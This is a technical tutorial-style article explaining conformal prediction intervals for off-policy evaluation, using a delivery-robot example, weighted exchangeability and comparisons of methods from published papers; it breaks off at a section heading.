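# Conformal prediction intervals for the returns of a new policy, built from another policy's data

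## Logged data, policies and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a prediction into an interval that contains the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. It works with any predictive model and any amount of data. Off-policy prediction is the task of predicting what will happen under an untried decision rule, using data collected under a different rule. Such forecasts need a margin of error more than most, but conformal prediction is hard to apply to them because it relies on the new case resembling the recorded ones, and a new decision rule tends to make it differ.

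### Policies and the records they leave

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The notation π(a | x) means the probability that policy π takes action a in context x. The context is everything on record when the episode starts, such as a patient's file, a customer's history or the initial state of a machine. An episode is one complete run, from that starting point to the last outcome. It may contain a single action, as when a website picks one video to recommend, or hundreds. The return of an episode is its total reward, or its total cost where lower is better.

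A contextual bandit is the case with a single action, and much of the theory starts there. The log consists of triples (X_i, A_i, Y_i), where X_i is the context, A_i the action and Y_i the outcome of case i. The logging policy, often called the behavior policy, is the one that produced the log. The target policy is the one whose outcomes we want to predict before running it.

Running a target policy is the obvious way to learn about it, but *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) points out that limited resources or ethics often rule that out. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) names healthcare and marketing among the fields where a trial run is often impractical. A clinic, for example, cannot put patients on an unproven dosing rule merely to see how widely their results vary, but it does have years of records from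 the rule it uses now.

Those files are useful because a change of policy changes rather little. The same kinds of patients arrive, and the same drug at the same dose has the same effects on them. Only the mix of actions differs. In symbols, the distribution of the outcome in context x under policy π is

P_π(y | x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · P(y | x, a),

and the factor P(y | x, a) does not depend on π. Taufiq and colleagues build their method on this decomposition.

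Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The cost of a delivery is uniform on 0 to 10 on the slow route and uniform on 0 to 20 on the fast route. The logging policy takes the fast route 20 percent of the time, and the target policy would take it 70 percent of the time. The fast route costs twice as much on average, but the operator wants quicker deliveries and has to budget for them. All deliveries start under the same conditions, so there is no context, and each episode has one action. The operator wants an upper bound that holds with 90 percent probability on the cost of the next delivery under the target policy.

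### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, published a few years after Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the first form of conformal prediction. For now, the description below assumes that the policy has not changed, so the next delivery comes about in the same way as the logged ones.

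1. Split the data in two. On one part, fit any model at all, for instance a regression f(x) that predicts the outcome from the context.
2. Use the model to define a score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the prediction for x. The plainest choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Compute the score of each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration data, which played no role in the fitting.
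4. Pick an error rate α (0.1 for a 90 percent interval), compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α) and round it up to a whole number. The k-th smallest calibration score is the threshold q.
5. For a new context x, keep every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

With the absolute error as the score, the last step gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The robot needs even less. Without a context there is nothing to fit, and the cost itself can serve as the score, since the operator only minds costs that are too high. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives this bare version, a one-sided region for a list of plain numbers, as the simplest example of the method. Suppose that the log holds 19 deliveries with these costs, in increasing order:

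0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.6, 3.2, 3.8, 4.1, 4.7, 5.3, 5.9, 6.4, 6.8, 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.3, 9.8, 14.2

Here n = 19, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest cost, 9.8, is the 90 percent upper bound for the next delivery.

When there are too few calibration cases, k is larger than n. With 8 logged deliveries, for example, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only 8 costs. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold to infinity in that case, so the interval is valid but uninformative because it contains every possible outcome. A finite bound requires at least 9 calibration cases for 90 percent coverage and at least 99 for 99 percent.

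### Why the 18th smallest is enough

The proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable because every order is equally likely, although the draws are not independent (an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely). Monthly sales with a rising trend are not exchangeable.

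If the 19 logged costs and the unknown cost of the next delivery are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new cost is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has rank 18 or lower with probability 18/20, which is 90 percent.

The bound is the 18th smallest of the 19 logged costs, and it holds exactly when the new cost has rank 18 or lower among all 20 costs. In that case, at most 17 logged costs lie below the new cost, so the 18th smallest lies above it. If the new cost has rank 19 or 20, at least 18 logged costs lie below it, so it exceeds the bound. The bound therefore holds with probability 90 percent.

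Nothing in this depends on the number 19. In general the probability is k/(n + 1). Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the probability is at least 1 − α, and because rounding up adds less than one to k, it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1):

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the new outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Lei and colleagues credit the lower bound to Vovk and proved the upper bound themselves. For the robot, the bounds are 90 and 95 percent, and the actual probability is 90 percent because k came out to exactly 18 without rounding. With 20 logged deliveries, k would be 19 and the probability 19/21, about 90.5 percent.

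Small samples need the n + 1. Without it, a threshold that covers 90 percent of 20 logged deliveries is the 18th smallest cost, and the probability that the next delivery stays below it is only 18/21, or 85.7 percent.

The lower bound on coverage still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound can fail. If every delivery cost exactly 5, the predicted limit on cost would be 5 and would hold every time, not 90 to 95 percent of the time. Lei and colleagues note that breaking ties at random removes the problem.

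The same argument applies to scores computed from a model. Once the score function is fixed, exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores, so the rank of the new score is again uniform. This is why the calibration data must stay out of the fitting. A model's errors are smaller on the cases it was trained on than on new cases, and intervals that reuse the training errors can, as Lei and colleagues warn, "grossly undercover". This rule is easy to break by accident. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst fits two models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data, and then uses the same data to set the threshold. The guarantee no longer applies, because the analyst's choice depended on the calibration outcomes and not on the new one.

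Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. For each candidate value of the new outcome, the analyst adds the candidate to the data, refits the model, and keeps the candidate if its score does not stand out from the rest. Every case is used for both fitting and calibration, which tends to give shorter intervals. Refitting for every candidate is infeasible with a large model, and the methods for logged decisions in Taufiq and colleagues and in Zhang and colleagues both split the data.

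### The score decides how useful the interval is

The proof of coverage does not depend on the quality of the score, so a poor model affects the width of the interval but not its coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise. The prediction set is then a random sample of the possible outcomes, which is useless even though it is just large enough to contain the right one as often as promised.

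Even among sensible scores, the choice matters. The absolute error gives an interval of the same width for every context, so when some contexts are far less predictable than others, the intervals for the predictable ones are wider than necessary. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local spread, |y − f(x)| / σ(x), lets the width vary, though the interval stays symmetric around the prediction.

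Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, proposed the score that much of the off-policy work uses. Their starting point is a model that estimates quantiles directly. For a 90 percent interval it estimates the value lo(x) that 5 percent of outcomes in context x fall below and the value hi(x) that 5 percent exceed. The range from lo(x) to hi(x) would already be the right interval if the estimates were perfect, which they are not, so the method calibrates it with the score

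s(x, y) = max{ lo(x) − y, y − hi(x) }.

The score is positive when the outcome lies outside the model's range and negative when it lies inside. Suppose the model predicts a range of [3, 9] for some context. An outcome of 11 lies two units outside and scores 2, while an outcome of 8 lies one unit inside the nearer end and scores −1. If the threshold q is 1.5, the model's ranges were too narrow, and the final interval widens to [1.5, 10.5]. If q is −0.5, they were too wide, and the interval shrinks to [3.5, 8.5].

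Romano and colleagues simulated data whose spread varies strongly with the context and built 90 percent intervals with each of the three methods. All three methods' intervals contained about 91 percent of the test outcomes, but their average length was 2.91 with the absolute error, 2.86 with the scaled error and 1.99 with the quantile score. Such uneven spread favours the quantile method, so the gap is probably larger than a typical user would see. However, Romano and colleagues also report shorter intervals from the quantile method in tests on eleven datasets.

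An upper bound on cost uses the one-sided score s(x, y) = y − hi(x), where hi(x) is now the estimated 90 percent quantile. The robot's case has no context, so hi(x) is a constant and the score ranks deliveries in the same order as cost.

### What "distribution-free" assumes

The literature calls these guarantees distribution-free, but they still depend on an assumption about the data. Lei and colleagues use the term to mean that coverage holds in finite samples "assuming only i.i.d. data", that is, independent draws from one distribution. That distribution need not be smooth or have a named shape such as a bell curve, the model need not be accurate, and the sample need not be large. Classical nonparametric statistics also avoids assuming a named shape, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it usually assumes smoothness.

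The guarantee requires the new case and the recorded ones to be exchangeable. It does not limit the interval's length. The 90 percent coverage is an average over calibration sets and contexts, so coverage may be much lower for a particular kind of patient.

Of these limits, the one on exchangeability is the most serious for policies. It concerns how the new outcome is produced, regardless of what the outcomes look like, and a new policy is meant to change how outcomes are produced.

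### The robot under its new policy

With a long log, the threshold for the robot settles at the 90th percentile of logged delivery costs, which is 10. Every slow delivery and half of the fast ones cost at most 10, so the share of deliveries at or below 10 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The operator's 90 percent upper bound is therefore 10.

Under the target policy, the share of deliveries that cost at most 10 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The bound therefore fails in 35 percent of episodes, although the operator planned for 10 percent.

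The bound was calculated correctly, but the step in the proof that makes every rank equally likely fails here. A delivery under the target policy is three and a half times as likely to take the fast route as a logged one, so the new cost lands near the top of the list too often, and swapping it with a logged cost would change the joint distribution. The logged costs are still exchangeable with one another, but not with the new cost. Collecting more logs does not help, because it only concentrates the threshold more tightly around 10.

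In this example the bound of 10 holds with probability 1 − p/2, where p is the share of deliveries on the fast route. It would always hold under a target policy that never used that route, so coverage can be higher or lower under the target policy than under the logging policy, and the old coverage figure alone is not enough to tell which. The operator does know how the policies differ, since the logging policy uses the fast route for 20 percent of deliveries and the target policy for 70 percent. The standard correction uses these shares to weight each logged case by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy.

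### Two standing assumptions

Any such correction requires the log to contain the right information. Two conditions ensure this, and all the methods that follow rely on them.

One condition is that no unrecorded cause influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose that a dispatcher sends the robot by the slow route whenever it rains, and that the log doesn't record the weather. Every fast delivery in the log then happened on a dry day. The target policy would take the fast route in the rain too, so the recorded costs of that route would be too low a guide. Zhang and colleagues state the condition formally. Let Y^a be the outcome that an episode would have had under action a. Then, given the context X, the collection of all the Y^a must be independent of the logged action. The condition holds by design when a computer program chose the logged actions at random, with probabilities that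 depended only on the recorded context. When people chose the actions, whether the condition holds is a matter of judgment and can't be checked from the log, because the log doesn't include the unrecorded causes.

Zhang and colleagues add a milder condition, consistency, which requires the recorded outcome to be the one that the recorded action would produce for that episode. The decomposition above also assumes that the routes stay the same. If the city digs up the road after the switch to the new policy, even careful use of the old log can't correct for the change.

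The other standing assumption is that, in each context, the logs include every action the target policy may take there. The robot's log satisfies this, since 20 percent of the logged deliveries took the fast route. If the logging policy had never used that route, the log would contain no cost above 10, and nobody could estimate from it how often costs of 15 will occur. An action that appears once in a thousand episodes meets the condition but provides very little data.

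Papers differ in what they require of the logging policy. Zhang and colleagues require the logging probability of every action to stay above some fixed positive number in every context. Taufiq and colleagues state their coverage result under a weaker condition on outcomes, that any outcome possible in a context under the target policy must also be possible there under the logging policy. This condition is enough for the correction to exist mathematically, but it may not be enough to estimate the correction from the log. Suppose that slow deliveries could also cost up to 20 and that the logging policy never took the fast route. The condition on outcomes would hold, but computing the correction would still require the cost distribution of the fast route, and the log would have no fast deliveries from which to estimate it.

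## Deciding what to bound: one episode or the average

The weights adjust the logged data to the new policy, but the operator still has to decide whether to bound the cost of the next delivery or the average cost per delivery. The choice can change whether a policy looks acceptable. Under the target policy, the average cost is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, which is within a limit of 10, but 35 percent of deliveries cost more than 10.

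A prediction interval is a range for an outcome that has not happened yet, such as the next delivery, while a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown number, such as the average. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and note that most work on off-policy evaluation concerns the average.

The average for a given context, such as the expected hospital stay of patients with identical medical records, is easy to confuse with a forecast for one patient. A range for this average is a confidence interval. If such patients stay for 12 days on average, a particular patient may still go home earlier or later.

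### What more data does to each range

To estimate the target policy's average cost from the log, the operator multiplies each logged cost by its weight and averages the products. A slow delivery has weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a fast one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A slow delivery that cost 6 counts as 2.25, and a fast one that cost 12 counts as 42. In the long run the products average 0.8 × 0.375 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 10 = 8.5, the target policy's true average cost.

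The correction adds noise. The products have a standard deviation of about 16.1, compared with 5.6 for the costs of deliveries under the target policy. With 1,000 logged cases, the normal approximation gives a 95 percent margin of 1.96 × 16.1/√1,000, or about 1.0. A thousand deliveries under the target policy would give a margin of 0.35, so the operator needs about eight times as many logged cases for the same precision. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of cases would cut the margin to about 0.6 but introduce a small bias.

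The 90 percent upper bound for one delivery is about 17.1. Only fast deliveries can cost more than 10, and one in seven fast deliveries costs more than 17.1, so the share of all deliveries above the bound is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. The operator can compute this bound by reweighting the logged costs.

| Logged cases | 95% confidence interval for the average | Chance that the next delivery falls inside it | 90% upper bound for the next delivery |
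|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 to 9.5 | 13% | about 17.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 to 8.8 | 4% | about 17.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 to 8.6 | 1.3% | about 17.1 |

The confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times narrower. The prediction bound approaches 17.1 as the log grows, and with 1,000 cases it is usually within about 1 of that value. It doesn't keep shrinking because deliveries would vary just as much even if the operator knew the cost distribution exactly.

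### Upper bounds on cost

Both ranges can also be one-sided, like the operator's upper bound on cost. For the robot, a two-sided 90 percent prediction interval leaves out 5 percent of outcomes at each end and runs from about 0.8 to 18.6. The one-sided version leaves out the whole 10 percent at the top, which lowers the upper limit to 17.1. The upper end of the two-sided interval is still a safe 90 percent bound, but it is higher than necessary because 95 percent of deliveries stay below it.

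For the average, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound with 1,000 cases is 8.5 + 1.645 × 16.1/√1,000, or about 9.3. This is below the limit of 10, so the operator can conclude that the policy meets the limit on average cost. If the estimate is 8.5, a little over 300 logged cases are enough to reach that conclusion. When the outcome is a reward, the useful bound is a lower bound.

### Why neither range can stand in for the other

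The third column of the table shows how well a confidence interval works as a forecast. With 1,000 cases, the interval misses the next delivery 87 percent of the time, and with more data it misses more often.

The opposite mistake, reading a prediction interval as a bound on the average, is harder to spot because the interval is usually wide enough to contain the average too. The robot's interval from 0.8 to 18.6, for example, contains its average of 8.5. But the 90 percent guarantee doesn't ensure this. If one in a hundred of another robot's deliveries ends in a crash that costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average cost is 10. A 90 percent upper prediction bound from a long log is 0, which is correct for a single delivery, since 99 percent of deliveries cost nothing, but wrong as a bound on the average.

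You can convert each kind of bound into the other, but the converted bounds are very loose. If costs cannot exceed 20 and at most 10 percent of deliveries cost more than 17.1, the average is at most 0.9 × 17.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 17.4, which is too high to show that the average meets a limit of 10. In the other direction, Markov's inequality limits the share of non-negative costs above a level t to the average divided by t. An average of 8.5 therefore guarantees only that at most 10 percent of deliveries cost more than 85, which is uninformative because no delivery can cost more than 20.

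The crash example also shows a weakness of the confidence interval. A log of 100 deliveries contains no crash with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The estimated average is then 0, and because the sample has no spread, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width around the wrong number. Taufiq and colleagues also note that outliers can make averages misleading in small samples, and they mention medians and other quantiles as more robust alternatives. But a median does not reflect rare crashes, so it would not help an operator who has to pay for them.

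### Matching the range to the requirement

A constraint on expected cost requires an upper confidence bound on the average. This constraint is appropriate when gains on some episodes offset losses on others, as in a yearly delivery budget. The robot meets it because its upper bound is 9.3 and the limit is 10.

Suppose instead that the rule caps the share of bad episodes, so that at most 10 percent of deliveries may cost more than 10. This share is again a fixed unknown number, so the operator can estimate it as an average, counting each logged delivery above 10 as its weight and every other one as 0. With 1,000 cases, the estimate is 35 percent plus or minus 6.5 points, so the policy clearly fails.

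A prediction bound addresses the same requirement by instead fixing the share at 10 percent and reporting the corresponding cost, 17.1. However, the 90 percent is an average over possible logs, and the operator has only one. If that log contains unusually cheap fast deliveries, the bound will be too low for every later delivery. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this problem. Its "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is that, with high probability over the log, the interval covers at least the stated share of new outcomes. This guarantee is more suitable for a cap on bad episodes because it concerns the bound the operator will use.

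A warning for one patient needs a prediction interval that depends on that patient's context. Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with precision medicine and online recommendation, where the decision concerns one patient or visitor. Their data from a short-video platform are also heavy-tailed, with a few outcomes far larger than the rest, so an average describes them poorly.

Some requirements concern the worst episodes as a group, instead of all episodes or a single one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst share of episodes. The worst 10 percent of the robot's deliveries have costs from 17.1 to 20, and their CVaR is about 18.6. Although CVaR describes the tail, it is a fixed number like the plain average, so the appropriate range for it is a confidence interval.

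### Intervals for "the policy's value" in two papers

Published descriptions do not always distinguish these targets. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends conformal prediction to episodes with many steps and describes the goal as an interval for the value function, the expected total reward from a given initial state. At one point it even defines the outcome Y as that value. But in the construction itself, y is the sum of the rewards along one recorded trajectory, and the calibration data are pairs of an initial state and such a sum. A log can supply only these sums, because an expected value cannot be observed in a single run.

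All four of their coverage results therefore concern the return of one new episode under the target policy. In the experiments section, they correctly call the result a prediction interval for the cumulative return. The guarantee does not apply if a reader takes the interval as a 90 percent range for the value, which is the average return. The interval would contain that average almost every time for the delivery robot and miss it for the crashing robot.

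*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated episodes from a generative model to the logged ones and proposes two methods with different targets.

CP-Gen is meant to bound the value from a given initial state s. It pairs each logged episode with simulated ones from the same state, computes the difference in return for each pair, and uses weighted conformal prediction to build a band for these differences under the target policy. The final interval is the simulator's value estimate plus this band.

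The coverage theorem for CP-Gen concerns the difference within one new pair, whereas the value depends on the average difference. Marginal coverage of a new pair therefore does not guarantee coverage of the value, although Mandyam and colleagues argue that it is sufficient because the value is itself an expectation. Suppose the simulator for the crashing robot never produces a crash. The difference is 0 in 99 percent of pairs, so a long log gives a 95 percent band that contains only 0. This band covers the next pair 99 percent of the time, but the resulting interval for the value also contains only 0, while the true value is 10.

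The interval can also be far too wide. Suppose the simulator for the delivery robot is perfect, so its estimate of 8.5 is exactly right. The difference in cost between a real and a simulated delivery still varies because both costs are random, and its central 95 percent range is about −15.3 to 15.3. CP-Gen would then give an interval of −6.8 to 23.8 for the average, which is wider than the full range of possible costs and would not narrow with more data.

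Mandyam and colleagues did test whether the interval contained the true value, which is what they care about. With a 95 percent target, CP-Gen succeeded in 92 to 98 percent of runs in four settings: an inventory simulation, a sepsis simulation, a simulated running robot and hospital records. These figures are all compatible with 95 percent, because there were only 50 runs per setting, and 25 for the running robot. They are reasonable evidence that the interval works in those settings, but the theorem does not explain why. One entry looks like an error, because Mandyam and colleagues count the interval of Foffano and colleagues for the running robot, 1,750 to 1,940, as covering a true value of about 1,990.

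Comparing the lengths of these intervals is not very informative either. In the inventory simulation, CP-Gen's interval is 5,532 units long, and the interval from the method of Foffano and colleagues is 8,550. But the longer interval's proven guarantee is for the next return, so it has to be at least as wide as the spread of the returns.

DR-PPI, the other method in *PERRY*, does give a confidence interval for the policy's value averaged over initial states. It works in four steps:

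1. Split the log into halves and fit a generative model on one half.
2. Simulate the target policy with that model and average the returns.
3. On the other half, weight each real return to match the target policy, subtract the average simulated return from the same initial state, and add the mean of these differences to the estimate as a correction.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

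The range around the result comes from a normal approximation. Mandyam and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches the stated level as the amounts of real and simulated data grow without limit, so it has no finite-sample guarantee. They also recommend capping the largest weights in some cases, but their theory does not account for the bias this adds.

In the tests, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true average in 96 to 98 percent of runs. Without the correction, pooling real and simulated episodes in the inventory simulation gave an interval from about −808 to −754, when the true average was −429. Compared with using real data alone, DR-PPI shortened the interval by about a quarter for sepsis (from 1.58 to 1.19) but hardly at all for the running robot. The robot simulation is deterministic, and Mandyam and colleagues did not expect simulated episodes to reduce the noise much there.

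### Bounds on the whole distribution of outcomes

An operator with several requirements to meet could estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under the target policy and check each requirement against it. Let F(t) be the share of that policy's episodes with an outcome of at most t. The estimate of F(t) is the sum of the weights of the logged cases with outcomes of at most t, divided by the total number of logged cases. This is the calculation above for the share of deliveries over 10, repeated at every threshold.

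Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, prove how far the estimated curve can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every t is at most

ε = 4 w_max log(4/δ)/n + 2 √(2 w_2 log(4/δ)/n),

where w_max is the largest weight and w_2 is the average squared weight under the logging policy. For the robot w_max is 3.5 and w_2 is about 2.56. With 95 percent confidence, ε is about 0.36 for 1,000 cases and 0.03 for 100,000.

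An error bound on the curve also bounds the error in other quantities. For costs between 0 and 20, the error in the average is at most 20ε, and Huang and colleagues derive similar constants for the variance and CVaR. These bounds all hold at once because they follow from the same bound on the curve. For the robot with 1,000 cases, the margin on the average would be 7.2 instead of 1.0. It is wider partly because the guarantee holds in finite samples without a normal approximation, and partly because it covers the whole curve when the question concerns only the average.

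The same curve gives an upper limit on the 90th percentile of delivery cost. With 100,000 cases this limit is about 18.0, above the true value of 17.1. With 1,000 cases it is 20, the largest possible cost, so it is uninformative. A conformal bound is close to 17.1 with 1,000 cases, but its guarantee is weaker because the 90 percent coverage holds only on average over logs.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) derives similar bounds for episodes with several steps. The method computes confidence intervals for F at a few chosen thresholds, then extends them to a band around the whole curve using the fact that F never decreases. It bounds any other quantity by finding the curves within the band that make that quantity largest and smallest. The method requires the logging policy's action probabilities, and the variance of its estimates grows exponentially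 with the length of the episode.

Both methods describe the policy as a whole, so they give every context the same range. Taufiq and colleagues object that such ranges can be overly conservative, and uninformative when some contexts are much less predictable than others. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are stable and stay between 0 and 2 days, while the other half are unstable and stay between 0 and 20 days, with all lengths in each range equally likely. The 90 percent upper bound for the whole clinic is 16 days, which is far too high for stable patients, and one in five unstable patients stays longer than that. Separate 90 percent bounds would be 1.8 days for stable patients and 18 days for unstable ones.

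The 16 days are still the right figure for questions about the clinic, such as how long a stay 90 percent of its beds should allow for. The figure is unsuitable only as a warning for one patient. With two groups, the clinic could apply the method of Huang and colleagues to each group separately, although with half the cases in each, the margin would be at least 1.4 times as wide. If the context is a full patient file, hardly any two patients match, so the clinic needs a model that predicts the range from the file and a way to calibrate it for the new policy.

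## Reweighting logged outcomes to match the new policy

An analyst can calibrate a model for a new policy with the same logged scores as before by giving more weight to cases that are typical of the target policy and less to those it seldom produces. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this without losing the coverage guarantee, using a method called weighted conformal prediction.

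### Which of the pooled cases is the new one?

Suppose someone shuffles a new case in with 19 logged ones and shows you all 20. If the cases are exchangeable, each has a 1/20 chance of being the new one. If the new case comes from a different policy, some cases are more likely than others to be the new one.

Suppose two robot deliveries cost 4 and 15. One is from the log and the other is a new delivery under the target policy, but we don't know which is which. Under the logging policy, the probability density of a cost is 0.8/10 + 0.2/20 = 0.09 up to 10 and 0.2/20 = 0.01 from 10 to 20. Under the target policy, it is 0.065 up to 10 and 0.035 from 10 to 20. The likelihood of the two costs is 0.09 × 0.035 = 0.00315 if the new delivery cost 15, and 0.01 × 0.065 = 0.00065 if it cost 4. The probability that the new delivery cost 15 is therefore 0.00315/(0.00315 + 0.00065), or 83 percent.

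The same reasoning works for any number of cases. Let z stand for a context and its outcome, p(z) for their density under the logging policy and p*(z) for their density under the target policy. The weight is w(z) = p*(z)/p(z). The joint density of n logged cases and one new case is then

p(z_1) ··· p(z_n) · p*(z_{n+1}) = w(z_{n+1}) · p(z_1) ··· p(z_{n+1}).

The long product on the right does not change when the cases change places, so only the weight depends on which case comes last. There are n! orderings that put a given case z_i last, and each has density w(z_i) times the same product. Dividing by the total over all orderings gives

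P(the new case is z_i, given the pile) = w(z_i) / (w(z_1) + ··· + w(z_{n+1})).

The weight is 0.035/0.01 = 3.5 for a cost above 10 and 0.065/0.09 = 0.722 for a cost up to 10. For the pile of two, this gives 3.5/(3.5 + 0.722), which is again 83 percent.

Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. Their more general definition requires the joint density to factor into one weight function for each case and a remaining factor that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which all the weight functions equal 1. If every case had its own weight function, the probability above would be a ratio of sums over all orderings, which would take far too long to compute for a real log. Here it simplifies to a fraction because only the new case comes from a different distribution.

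### From probabilities to a threshold

The new case has score s(z_i) with the probability just derived. Let Q be the smallest value such that the cases with scores up to Q have total probability at least 1 − α. The new score is then at most Q with probability at least 1 − α. This is true for every possible pile, so it is also true on average over piles.

The analyst cannot compute Q, though, because it depends on the new score, which is still unknown. The analyst instead computes the threshold as if the new score were infinite. This can only raise the threshold, so a new score below Q is also below the computed threshold. If the new score is above Q, treating it as infinite leaves the threshold at Q, so the score is still above it. The new score therefore falls below the computed threshold exactly when it falls below Q.

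The analyst sorts the logged scores and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest score, until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, which is not attached to any finite score. With equal weights, the sum reaches this share at the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, so the extra 1 in the ordinary rule is the weight of the new case.

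The proof uses the true weights only in the step that turns the ratio of likelihoods into the probability of being the new case. The rest of the argument works for any set of probabilities. A constant factor in the weights cancels in the fraction, but any other error makes the probabilities describe a different policy from the one the operator will run. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists a known or well-approximated ratio among the method's requirements. When the weights are estimated, coverage can fall short by up to the weight error.

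Writing the joint density as a product also assumes that the new case is independent of the log. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that the new distribution must be fixed in advance and not depend on which log was drawn. Tuning the target policy on the calibration cases breaks this condition.

Weighted conformal prediction has no general upper limit on coverage like the ordinary method's 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues explain that coverage can exceed the target by as much as the largest probability assigned to any one outcome. This excess is about 0.35 percentage points with 1,000 robot deliveries, but it can be more than 17 points with 19 deliveries.

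### A new policy shifts the outcomes, not the contexts

Tibshirani and colleagues wrote mainly about covariate shift, in which the contexts change but the outcome in a given context follows the same distribution. An example is a model trained in one hospital and used in another with older patients, if patients of the same age fare equally well in both. Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the context.

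A new policy does the reverse: it leaves the mix of patients alone but changes their treatment, and with it the distribution of outcomes for a given patient. As Taufiq and colleagues show, the density of the contexts therefore cancels from the weight, leaving

w(x, y) = P_π*(y | x) / P_πb(y | x) = Σ_a π*(a | x) P(y | x, a) / Σ_a πb(a | x) P(y | x, a),

where π* is the target policy and πb the logging policy. An operator who applied the covariate-shift formula to the contexts alone would give every case a weight of 1 and leave the robot's bound at 10.

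The problem can be treated as covariate shift by counting the action as part of the context, because changing the policy changes the mix of context-action pairs but not the distribution of outcomes for a given pair. The weight is then π*(a | x)/πb(a | x), the ratio used earlier for estimating averages. But the threshold depends on the weight of the new case, and if the target policy picks its actions at random, the new action is unknown before the episode starts. Weights that depend on the outcome instead of the action avoid this problem, because the analyst can try each possible outcome in turn.

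### The algorithm of Taufiq and colleagues

Taufiq and colleagues call their method conformal off-policy prediction. It has five steps.

1. Split the log into training and calibration data.
2. On the training data, fit a model of the outcome for each context and action, P̂(y | x, a), a model of the logging policy if its probabilities are not on record, and whatever model the score needs.
3. Compute the score and the weight of each calibration case.
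4. For the new context x, choose a grid of candidate outcomes. For each candidate y, compute its weight w(x, y) and the weighted threshold that goes with it.
5. Keep the candidates whose scores do not exceed their own thresholds.

With a handful of actions, the sums in the weight are easy to compute. With very many actions, or a continuous one such as a dose, Taufiq and colleagues approximate them by simulation. They draw h actions A*_1, …, A*_h from the target policy and h actions A_1, …, A_h from the fitted logging policy, and set

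ŵ(x, y) = [P̂(y | x, A*_1) + ··· + P̂(y | x, A*_h)] / [P̂(y | x, A_1) + ··· + P̂(y | x, A_h)].

Suppose the analyst did this for a robot delivery that cost 15, with h = 500 as in their synthetic test. About 350 of the target policy's draws and 100 of the logging policy's draws would be fast routes. Slow routes cannot cost 15, so the ratio would be about 3.5. The count of 100 typically varies by about 9, so the weight would typically be off by about 9 percent.

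The grid is necessary because each candidate changes the total weight. Under covariate shift, one threshold applies to every candidate in a given context. Under a policy change, a candidate that is more typical of the target policy puts more weight at infinity, which raises its threshold. Taufiq and colleagues used 100 equally spaced candidates and noted that a computer can check them in parallel.

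The remaining candidates may not form a single interval. Suppose the most expensive of the 19 logged deliveries from before had cost 9.9 instead of 14.2. All 19 then have weight 0.722. A candidate of up to 10 has the same weight, so its threshold is the 18th smallest cost, 9.8, as in the ordinary method. A candidate above 10 has weight 3.5, which puts 3.5/(19 × 0.722 + 3.5), or 20 percent, of the total weight at infinity. Its 90 percent threshold is therefore infinite, so it stays in. The result is the range from 0 to 9.8 plus everything above 10. Reporting a single range that includes the gap is safe, since adding outcomes cannot lower coverage.

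### The robot's bound moves from 10 to 17.1

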